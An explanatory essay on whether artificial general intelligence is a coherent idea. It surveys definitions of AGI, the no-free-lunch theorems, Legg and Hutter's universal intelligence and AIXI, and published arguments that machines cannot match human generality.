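# Is Artificial General Intelligence a Coherent Idea, or Would Advanced AI Be a Coordinated Set of Specialised Parts?

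## What does "general intelligence" mean, and what is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Several leading companies aim to build one, and a few researchers think that existing models already qualify. Others doubt the idea itself, arguing that nothing is truly general, including people, that generality comes in degrees, or that a very capable AI would be a collection of specialised programs under a coordinator.

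The word "general" marks a contrast with narrow systems. The usual example of a narrow system is IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

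GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a general system in the everyday sense. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text. People use it to draft letters, solve equations and identify what is in a photograph, though nobody built it for any one of those jobs. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tested it on ten areas of human cognition. It scored above zero in nine areas and zero in the tenth, storing new long-term memories. By that test, GPT-5 is still narrower than a person, though it is far broader than the chess computer Deep Blue.

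### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud was worried about arms races between countries with fully automated factories and armies. He used the phrase to mean AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can stand in for a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". It did not have to be conscious, or to have any skill that its job didn't require.

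The phrase caught on through a separate suggestion by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

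Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to the main alternative, "strong AI", partly because the opposite term, "weak AI", seemed rude to people who had built systems like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel liked that "general intelligence" echoed the g factor, the single statistical dimension psychologists use to summarise how people who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, "artificial general intelligence" became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field.

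### Five definitions

Legg and Hutter's definition is the broadest in common use: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their range includes every environment a computer could simulate, and they call the resulting score universal intelligence.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a stated scope of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its amount of practice and how far it had to generalise. On this definition, a program that needs millions of practice games to become good at one game is skilled, but that skill is weak evidence of intelligence.

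OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that new principles from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", classifies systems on a grid by breadth and by depth, meaning how well they perform compared with skilled adults. The copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo in the narrow column, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It marks the general cell at the same level "not yet achieved".

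Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AGI would "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They mean a single adult, and expressly exclude the combined expertise of all such adults. OpenAI's definition covers most paid work, which no single person can do. A system could therefore meet the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues and still be no use as a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be using different definitions.

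### Sorting and testing the definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sharply criticises the concept of artificial general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, is one of its four authors. The paper sorts definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

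They then propose three tests for a definition. It must be feasible, since a goal that theory rules out is of doubtful value. It must be internally consistent, so a definition that claims generality must be general in some meaningful way. It must also be assessable, with a clear measure of progress. In their view, every prominent definition fails at least one test. The table sorts the five definitions by their wording and includes these verdicts.

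| Definition | Do or learn? | Scope | Verdict of Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Chollet | Learn | A stated scope, with people as the benchmark | Not consistent |
| OpenAI | Do | The economically valuable part of what people do | Not assessable |
| Morris and colleagues | Do | What people do | Not feasible |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | What people do | Not consistent |

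Doing and learning are less separate than the table suggests. Legg and Hutter's agent starts out ignorant of its environment, so it can do well only by learning from rewards which actions work best. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks that a general system should manage.

The infeasibility objection is that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. This is a fair objection to the claim that a machine could excel at everything, but Legg and Hutter offered only a score, which can rank agents even if no real agent comes near the top. In their own comparison, a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments while Deep Blue can only play chess. The real problem with their measure is one of assessment,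 because, as they acknowledge, nobody can compute it exactly.

OpenAI's definition is also hard to assess, because the list of valuable work keeps growing and nobody could finish benchmarking a system against it. Goldfeder and colleagues include the definition twice in their table of failures, once under OpenAI's name as "not assessable" and once under the name of Morris and colleagues as "not consistent". They note that a definition can fail several tests and that they list only one failure for each. Still, their verdicts seem to depend more on which failure they chose to emphasise than on a set procedure.

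Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. One system would not already have to be good at everything, but someone would still have to say which tasks count. A system might learn a language in an hour but take a year to learn carpentry, so its overall speed would depend on how much weight each task is given. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of "utility" to other work.

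### An incoherent idea, or a loose name?

The charge of inconsistency bears most directly on whether AGI makes sense. The argument is that human abilities are a small subset of all possible abilities, so a definition based on them isn't general, and calling it general is a contradiction.

If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "human-range AI", the objection would disappear without any change to their test items. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that wording matters a great deal when it names the goal of an entire field. They argue that a belief that humans are general has led people to define AGI as the imitation of humans, which they consider far too limited. That may be good advice about what to aim for, but it gives no reason to think the target incoherent. Nothing can satisfy a contradictory description, whereas well-educated adults already have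 the abilities this target describes, so a physical system can have them.

The people who spread the term never meant it literally. Goertzel calls the word "general" problematic because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", but adds that some systems can be more general than others. Chollet writes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from Chollet's definition that general intelligence is a matter of degree.

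Majumdar (2026) makes a more careful objection in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success, and how much computing power, memory, time and outside help the system may use. For example, a hypothetical system might succeed at 95% of writing tasks and 20% of tasks that depend on remembering last month's conversations. If nine tasks in ten are writing tasks, its average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5%. If the two kinds are equally common, its average is 57.5%. With a threshold of 80% for "general", the same system would qualify only in the first case.

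Majumdar does not think "human-level" fills these gaps, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of human tasks. He is right that the phrase alone settles little, but researchers can specify the rest themselves, and some have begun to. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, on the same tasks and under the same conditions. Another team could reasonably choose a different sample, but once a team has fixed its sample, tasks and pass mark, whether a system passes is a factual question.

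"AGI" is a loose term, and people often use it to make incomplete claims. Neither problem makes the idea incoherent. But if "general" means good at literally every task, the difficulty lies in the idea itself as well as the wording.

### Three claims that people run together

Sceptics of AGI tend to move between three claims: that generality is a matter of degree, that strict generality (competence at every possible task) is impossible, and that an advanced AI system would work by coordinating specialised parts. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, although together they sound like one position.

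In a world with only a hundred tasks, one neural network might be able to do forty of them, another seventy, and a third all hundred. Generality would come in degrees, but complete generality would still be possible, because the third network would have it with no coordinator involved.

In one sense, "general" means what computer scientists call universal. A universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory. This property has no degrees, because a machine either has it or lacks it. Yet even a universal machine cannot correctly predict, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. This is the halting problem, one of Majumdar's examples of a task beyond any algorithm. Universality doesn't require coordinated parts, since a single undivided machine can have it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defended a sense of "general" close to this one.

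In the earlier example of a world with a hundred tasks, we could call a system general only if it can do all of them. A hundred specialists, each good at one task, would meet this definition when combined with a coordinator that sends every task to the right specialist. This system works entirely by coordination, even though generality here has no degrees and complete generality is possible.

Goldfeder and colleagues hold versions of all three claims, and their argument depends on the connections between them. They reason that because no system can do everything, we should build the strongest available specialists and, where necessary, combine them into larger systems. This follows only if breadth meaningfully reduces a system's performance on the tasks people care about. A machine could be very bad at nearly all conceivable tasks and still be better than every specialist at law, medicine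 and engineering. Experiments are needed to determine whether breadth does reduce performance in this way.

It is also unclear whether a coordinated set of specialised parts would be an alternative to AGI or a form of it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) records the worry that an ensemble of narrow abilities "is not obviously the same thing as general intelligence". Burnell and colleagues would count such an ensemble, because they judge a system by what it accomplishes and include any built-in tools and modules in the evaluation. They also point out that the human brain has modules.

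On the mainstream view, AGI means a system that roughly matches the range of human cognitive abilities. On this view, machines can approach that goal by degrees, no known result rules it out, and a system can count as AGI whether it is one model or many parts under a coordinator.

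## Can any system be good at every task?

If "every task" means every possible task, no system can be good at all of them. For example, a game could have two buttons, with only the first press counting. The left button gives a reward every minute from then on, and the right button gives nothing ever again. In a second game, the buttons are swapped. A player who doesn't know which game this is may be lucky, but no strategy does well in both. Greater intelligence would not help, because the player has nothing to learn from before the first press. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses games like these in its proofs and calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

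Strict generality is therefore impossible, even with unlimited computing power. A system might still do well on average across many tasks, depending on how heavily each task is weighted.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The best-known results about such averages are the "no free lunch" theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved them for search, where a program looks for a good option by trying one after another. For example, it might price delivery routes one at a time to find the cheapest. Every search method does equally well when its performance is averaged over all possible ways of assigning costs to the options, with each way given the same weight. On average, a method that always moves towards cheaper options finds the cheapest no sooner than one that moves towards more expensive options or one that picks at random.

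The proof assumes finitely many options and finitely many possible costs, which is true of anything on a digital computer. The program learns about the problem only by trying options, and trying the same option twice counts as one try. Its score depends on the costs it has found, not on its running time. The most contentious assumption is the equal weighting.

Wolpert had already published a version in 1996 for learning from examples, where a program is given some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. If all possible labellings are weighted equally, every learning method has the same average error rate on the inputs it hasn't seen, which is 50% for yes/no labels.

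A small example shows why. Suppose a room has three switches, A, B and C, and each one either turns on a lamp (yes) or does nothing (no). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. A learner tries A and B, then guesses what C does. When A and B give the same result, a "same again" learner guesses that C will match them, and a contrarian guesses that it won't. When A and B differ, both learners guess yes.

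| A | B | C | "Same again" | Contrarian | Equal weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong | 12.5% | 45% |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| yes | no | yes | right | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| yes | no | no | wrong | wrong | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no | yes | yes | right | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no | yes | no | wrong | wrong | 12.5% | 1.67% |
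| no | no | yes | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no | no | no | right | wrong | 12.5% | 45% |

With equal weights, each learner is right half the time, and so is any other rule. Whatever A and B do, two rows remain, one in which C works and one in which it doesn't. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the general theorem with the same kind of pairing. For every situation in which a method predicts well, there is an inverse situation in which it predicts badly.

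In a real room, though, the power is usually on or off for all the switches at once. The last column therefore puts 90% of the weight on the two rows in which all three switches work or all three fail, and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining six. If A and B both work, two rows are left, one where C works (45%) and one where it fails (1.67%). The chance that C works is then 45 ÷ (45 + 1.67), or about 96%. With only the weights changed, the "same again" learner is now right 93% of the time over all eight rows, and the contrarian 7%.

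Uneven weights don't always help with search. Someone looking for a working switch in this room still has no reason to try B before C. Igel and Toussaint (2004) show in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted problems if and only if the set includes every reshuffling of each problem's values among its options. Finding the lowest point in a landscape usually fails this condition. Real landscapes have slopes, so a step downhill is a useful clue. Randomly shuffling the heights among the squares of the map would destroy the slopes, and the result would no longer look like a real place. A set that contains only real landscapes therefore allows some methods to beat others.

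### Should every possible problem count equally?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) object in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the switch example, equal weights mean that A and B carry no information about C, so nobody can learn anything about C from them. They argue that anyone who concludes that all learning methods are equivalent must first justify that assumption, and that Wolpert hasn't.

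Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he uses equal weighting of problems as a tool for studying how methods and problems fit together, and never meant it as a description of the world. A method's expected performance is its average performance across problems, weighted by how probable each problem is, so a method does well when it is good at the problems that actually come up. Wolpert adds that knowing the weights are uneven doesn't justify any particular method, since they might favour the contrarian.

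Wolpert applies this to ordinary scientific practice. Researchers often choose between methods by holding back some data and keeping the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible worlds, keeping the method that predicts it worst would do just as well. Hardly anyone doubts that the usual practice is better, but according to Wolpert, nobody has stated exactly which assumptions about the world it relies on.

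Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker claim that doesn't involve an average. For any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. In the second row of the table, for example, the contrarian is right and "same again" is wrong. Every such method has a built-in bias towards some patterns, so none is best everywhere. Some methods may still be better than others in the world we live in.

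Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue against any definition of AGI that claims true generality, and in favour of specialised systems. The theorems do count against the claim that a system could be best at everything. But they don't support specialised systems, which do no better on average than any other system when all problems count equally.

### A score with unequal weights

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence avoids the tie by giving simple environments more weight. Some unevenness is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter define the score of an agent π as

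Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

- The agent π is any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- An environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward. The reward sets the goal, so each environment is also a task. One might be chess, with a reward for winning.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
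- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program. A random string of the same length almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself.
- The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit.

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests rely on this principle. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

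Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, though real ones would take more. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 20-bit environment and nothing in the other scores 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent that earns only half the reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing in the other scores 512 times as much.

### Why nobody can build the top scorer

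The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. Before each action, it would have to consider every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, weight each one by its simplicity, work out all possible futures, and choose the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can do this. The weights depend on the shortest program for each environment, and confirming that a program is the shortest means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those may run forever, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem.

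Leike and Hutter note that this means no computable agent gets the top score, although computable agents can come as close to it as anyone likes. Later rewards count for less in their version of the measure, so a program could come close by storing AIXI's first thousand or million moves in a table and doing anything afterwards. Such a program exists mathematically, but the proof doesn't help anyone write it, because filling in the table would require working out AIXI's moves.

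Another problem with the score is that the length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter observe that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one to the other. That hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but the score uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

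Leike and Hutter show how much harm this can do. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, they construct a language that gives a very high weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that uses this language will stick to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so, because departing from it seems too risky. If the policy gets only a third of the answers right in a yes/no prediction task, so will AIXI, although random guessing would get about half right.

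An AIXI based on one language can therefore score close to the minimum when the weights come from another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is also a language in which that policy scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter regard these languages as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to some trusted language would still leave somebody to choose the trusted language. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

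Universal intelligence was meant to avoid a human choice of tasks, but this result shows that choosing a programming language has the same effect. The measure is still useful as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AGI and superintelligence. The measure can also rank machines below that endpoint if reasonable choices of language put them in the same order.

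### Generality relative to tasks and a budget

Majumdar makes the choice of tasks part of the definition of AGI. A system must meet nine conditions, including succeeding at most tasks, adapting quickly to new ones, benefiting from earlier ones and accurately judging its own chances of success. Each condition refers to details that he wants people to specify when they talk about AGI, such as how often each task comes up (the distribution) and how much computing power and time the system gets (the budget). The budget matters as much as the tasks, because a system that writes a sound contract in an hour might write a useless one if given ten seconds.

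The same system can therefore be an AGI under one distribution and not under another, as the earlier example of writing and memory tasks showed. Majumdar proves this by taking one task the system does well and one it does badly, then putting all of the distribution's weight on one or the other.

Another theorem concerns how a shift in the mix of tasks can stop a system from meeting the definition. Majumdar describes the shifts that can do this as arbitrarily small, but his proof needs a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the definition demands success at 95% of tasks, weighted by how often they come up, and a system succeeds at everything except reading Sumerian, which nobody ever asks for. The system no longer qualifies if Sumerian grows to 6% of the work. A shift smaller than 5% is enough only if the system already fails at some of its tasks. If it were failing at 4%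 of them, a shift of just over 1% would be enough. The same is true of any pass mark. An exam can still be good even though a student who passed by one mark might have failed on slightly different questions.

Majumdar also proves that no procedure can correctly determine from code, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. He concludes that it makes no sense for an AI to improve itself by a process that depends on certifying its own generality. The proof applies Rice's theorem from 1953, which covers every non-trivial question about what programs do. The theorem also rules out a general procedure for determining whether a program always makes legal chess moves, yet programmers can check a particular chess program.

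The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever. If the budget sets a fixed time limit and the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run every task and count the successes. Testing a random sample is more practical and gives strong evidence, but not certainty. An agent that fails at least 5% of tasks has at most a 0.6% chance of passing 100 randomly drawn ones.

The paper's definition is new, but most of its mathematics is standard. The theorem that no AGI is independent of its task distribution rests on the fact that the lowest possible weighted average of a set of scores is the lowest score. The result on transfer, meaning how much practice on some tasks helps with others, is a known bound from information theory, and Majumdar writes of it that "No special properties of AGI are used". The bound limits how far results on practice tasks can differ on average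 from results on the whole distribution, so it concerns the evidence for transfer more than transfer itself.

Majumdar's theorem against universal robustness has a gap. He concludes that a system fails the robustness condition if some change to the tasks harms its performance on any share of them, however small. That would follow only if the condition allowed no failures, but his allows some.

### What real tasks have in common

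How much one system can do therefore depends on what real tasks share. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real tasks share a great deal, because real data are simple in Kolmogorov's sense. If a string of bits comes from coin tosses, the chance that some program can shorten it by ten bits or more is at most 1 in 512. An average that counts every possible dataset equally is therefore almost entirely an average over data with no pattern to find. They also prove that, once a randomly labelled dataset is large enough, no model of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing. But when they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and of most of the tables they tried, the results were far smaller than random labels would allow.

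They then tested whether a model designed for one kind of data could learn another. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel per column. They then trained a type of network designed for photographs on these images. Such a network is built to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, which are meaningless when the pixels are columns of a table. The network still predicted well, and its bias toward simple solutions accounted for nearly all of its success.

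Language models have a similar bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew more complex, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random settings, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones.

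Goldblum and colleagues argue that a program can choose the right method for each problem, although people often take the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that an expert must do so. Suppose a program tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. With a probability above 99%, that model's error rate on new data of the same kind will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on those examples. A single learner could therefore contain many specialised methods and pick among them, but trying 100 million models would take an enormous amount of computation.

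Wolpert replies that such arguments assume a world that favours simple patterns, and so are consistent with his theorems. He is right, and Goldblum and colleagues can accept this. They offer evidence that the assumption holds for the data people use, and that neural networks already have a suitable bias. No proof can guarantee that the assumption will continue to hold, but every scientific prediction has the same weakness.

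The evidence has narrower limits that matter more in practice. Somebody chose to collect the datasets in these experiments, probably because they expected to find a pattern. Simple data can also be very hard to learn from. A good random-number generator is a short program, yet its output looks patternless to anyone who doesn't know its starting value. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple problems that require repeating a step many times.

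### What the theorems rule out

No system can succeed in every computable environment, and no learning method is best for every problem. No computer program can reach the top universal-intelligence score, and no test can always determine correctly from a program's code whether it is an AGI.

These theorems do not rule out a machine that can do what people can do. They apply to anything that learns by computation, including the human brain if it learns that way, and people still manage human tasks. Proving that machines cannot match people would require a different argument, one that identifies something brains do and computers can't.

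The theorems also do not determine how broad a system can be before its performance suffers. That depends on how much structure the tasks share and how much computing power is available, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

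## Is there a proof that machines cannot match human generality?

There is no such proof. Several authors have offered arguments that would amount to one, but each has a step that fails or that nobody has proved. Matching people is a weaker target than succeeding at every task, so these arguments need a premise about people as well as one about computers. One test is whether they would also apply to brains. A brain is a physical object that acquires human abilities, so an argument that rules this out must contain a mistake.

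### The intractability argument

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that creating human-like AI is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed quickly becomes impractical as the situations the AI must handle become more complex. For example, increasing the input from 10 bits to 100 makes a method that takes n³ steps on n bits 1,000 times slower, but makes one that takes 2ⁿ steps about 10²⁷ times slower. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like program exists, but claim that nobody can find it in a realistic amount of time.

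They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. Her data are pairs, each with a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B(s) contains those that a person might show in that situation. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The learning method may also fail often, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

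The proof relies on a second problem, which has nothing to do with people. Given strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, the task is to decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The task is hard because labels can follow a short rule that depends on a secret key and still look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

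Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on fresh strings.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If that program beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

This would solve the second problem quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They say the same of systems made from specialised parts, because if engineers could quickly model each human ability and quickly join the models together, they would have a fast method for the whole.

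*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) traces the error to the range of data the proof allows. Dr. Ingenia's data come from human behaviour, but step 2 gives her method data from any source that a fast program can generate. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on secret codes. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method learns from every such source, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

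He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would now show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would also show that learning to sort pictures into dark and bright ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

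The proof also leaves out the learner's built-in assumptions. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, no method does well on everything, but a method can do well on structured data, and human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow a grammar. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved it impossible to find a learner with the right assumptions for all human behaviour, not that anyone will find one.

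One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a secret code, such as encrypting messages by hand. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that the problem may become easy once the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the key, no learner can predict the result, but neither could another person.

In its general form, the theorem applies to children too. A child cannot learn from every possible source of data, but she learns to behave like the people around her because human behaviour is not an arbitrary source and her brain is suited to it. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) makes a related point about evolution, a physical process that produced people. If producing human minds is intractable for any physical process,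 then either our existence was an exponentially unlikely accident or the standard assumptions about hard problems are false. Evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so this argument leaves Dr. Ingenia's exact problem open, but it counts against the broader claim that human-level minds are intractable to make.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail even their low standard of beating chance. That is hard to believe of language models, because they usually give sensible replies to questions and a random string of letters almost never would. The theorem itself concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no list of successes can refute it. But AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, and a proof can be correct without resembling human work. A machine can therefore match people at difficult intellectual work without imitating them, which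 makes the theorem less relevant to AGI even if someone repairs it.

### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. Saba (2022), in a review of the book, calls it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". In outline, it runs:

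1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in their surroundings.
2. Building a machine with equal intelligence requires a mathematical model that predicts such a system accurately.
3. No mathematical model can do that.
4. Therefore, nobody can build such a machine.

The weather and the stock market are also complex systems. Another review, Simon (2023), lists seven features that the book attributes to such systems. For example, their parts and boundaries change over time, a supply of energy keeps them from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can have large effects later.

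Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the third premise in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, taken from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 90% of the original money, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents.

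Machine learning works reliably when new data resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future keeps departing from the past, and good results on old data don't guarantee good results later. Their gamble example doesn't support this argument, because the odds never change. A program could learn them from past rounds and warn people not to play. Landgrebe and Smith also say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. Even where the world does change, the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible for machines, and people have no guarantee either.

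Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that nobody can fully model a brain with the mathematics now available. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they mention the proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that one does. They provide no such proof for brains. To rule out help from future mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

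In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are materialists, and they don't claim that a complex system is uncomputable once someone knows these. Their claim about what people can measure and model may well be true, but it cannot establish their conclusion, that no machine will ever achieve AGI, unless building AGI requires modelling a brain in this way.

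The second premise is that it does, which is the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport points out that AGI researchers want a machine that can do what people do, which doesn't require copying anyone's brain. Simon compares the problem to modelling hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without predicting what any particular person will do next.

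Landgrebe and Smith also support the second premise by arguing that an intelligent machine would need accurate models of the complex world around it. Simon replies that people cope with hurricanes partly by using flawed computer models. If flawed models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope with hurricanes either.

This version of the argument would therefore apply to brains too. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains respond suitably to new situations without preparation, so accurate mathematical prediction cannot be necessary for intelligence. They could answer that brains don't work by running a model, whereas computers have to. But they would then need to identify something useful that brains do and computers can't. Complexity alone isn't enough, since Simon notes that neural networks show several of the seven features during training.

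Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case when they question test scores. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse.

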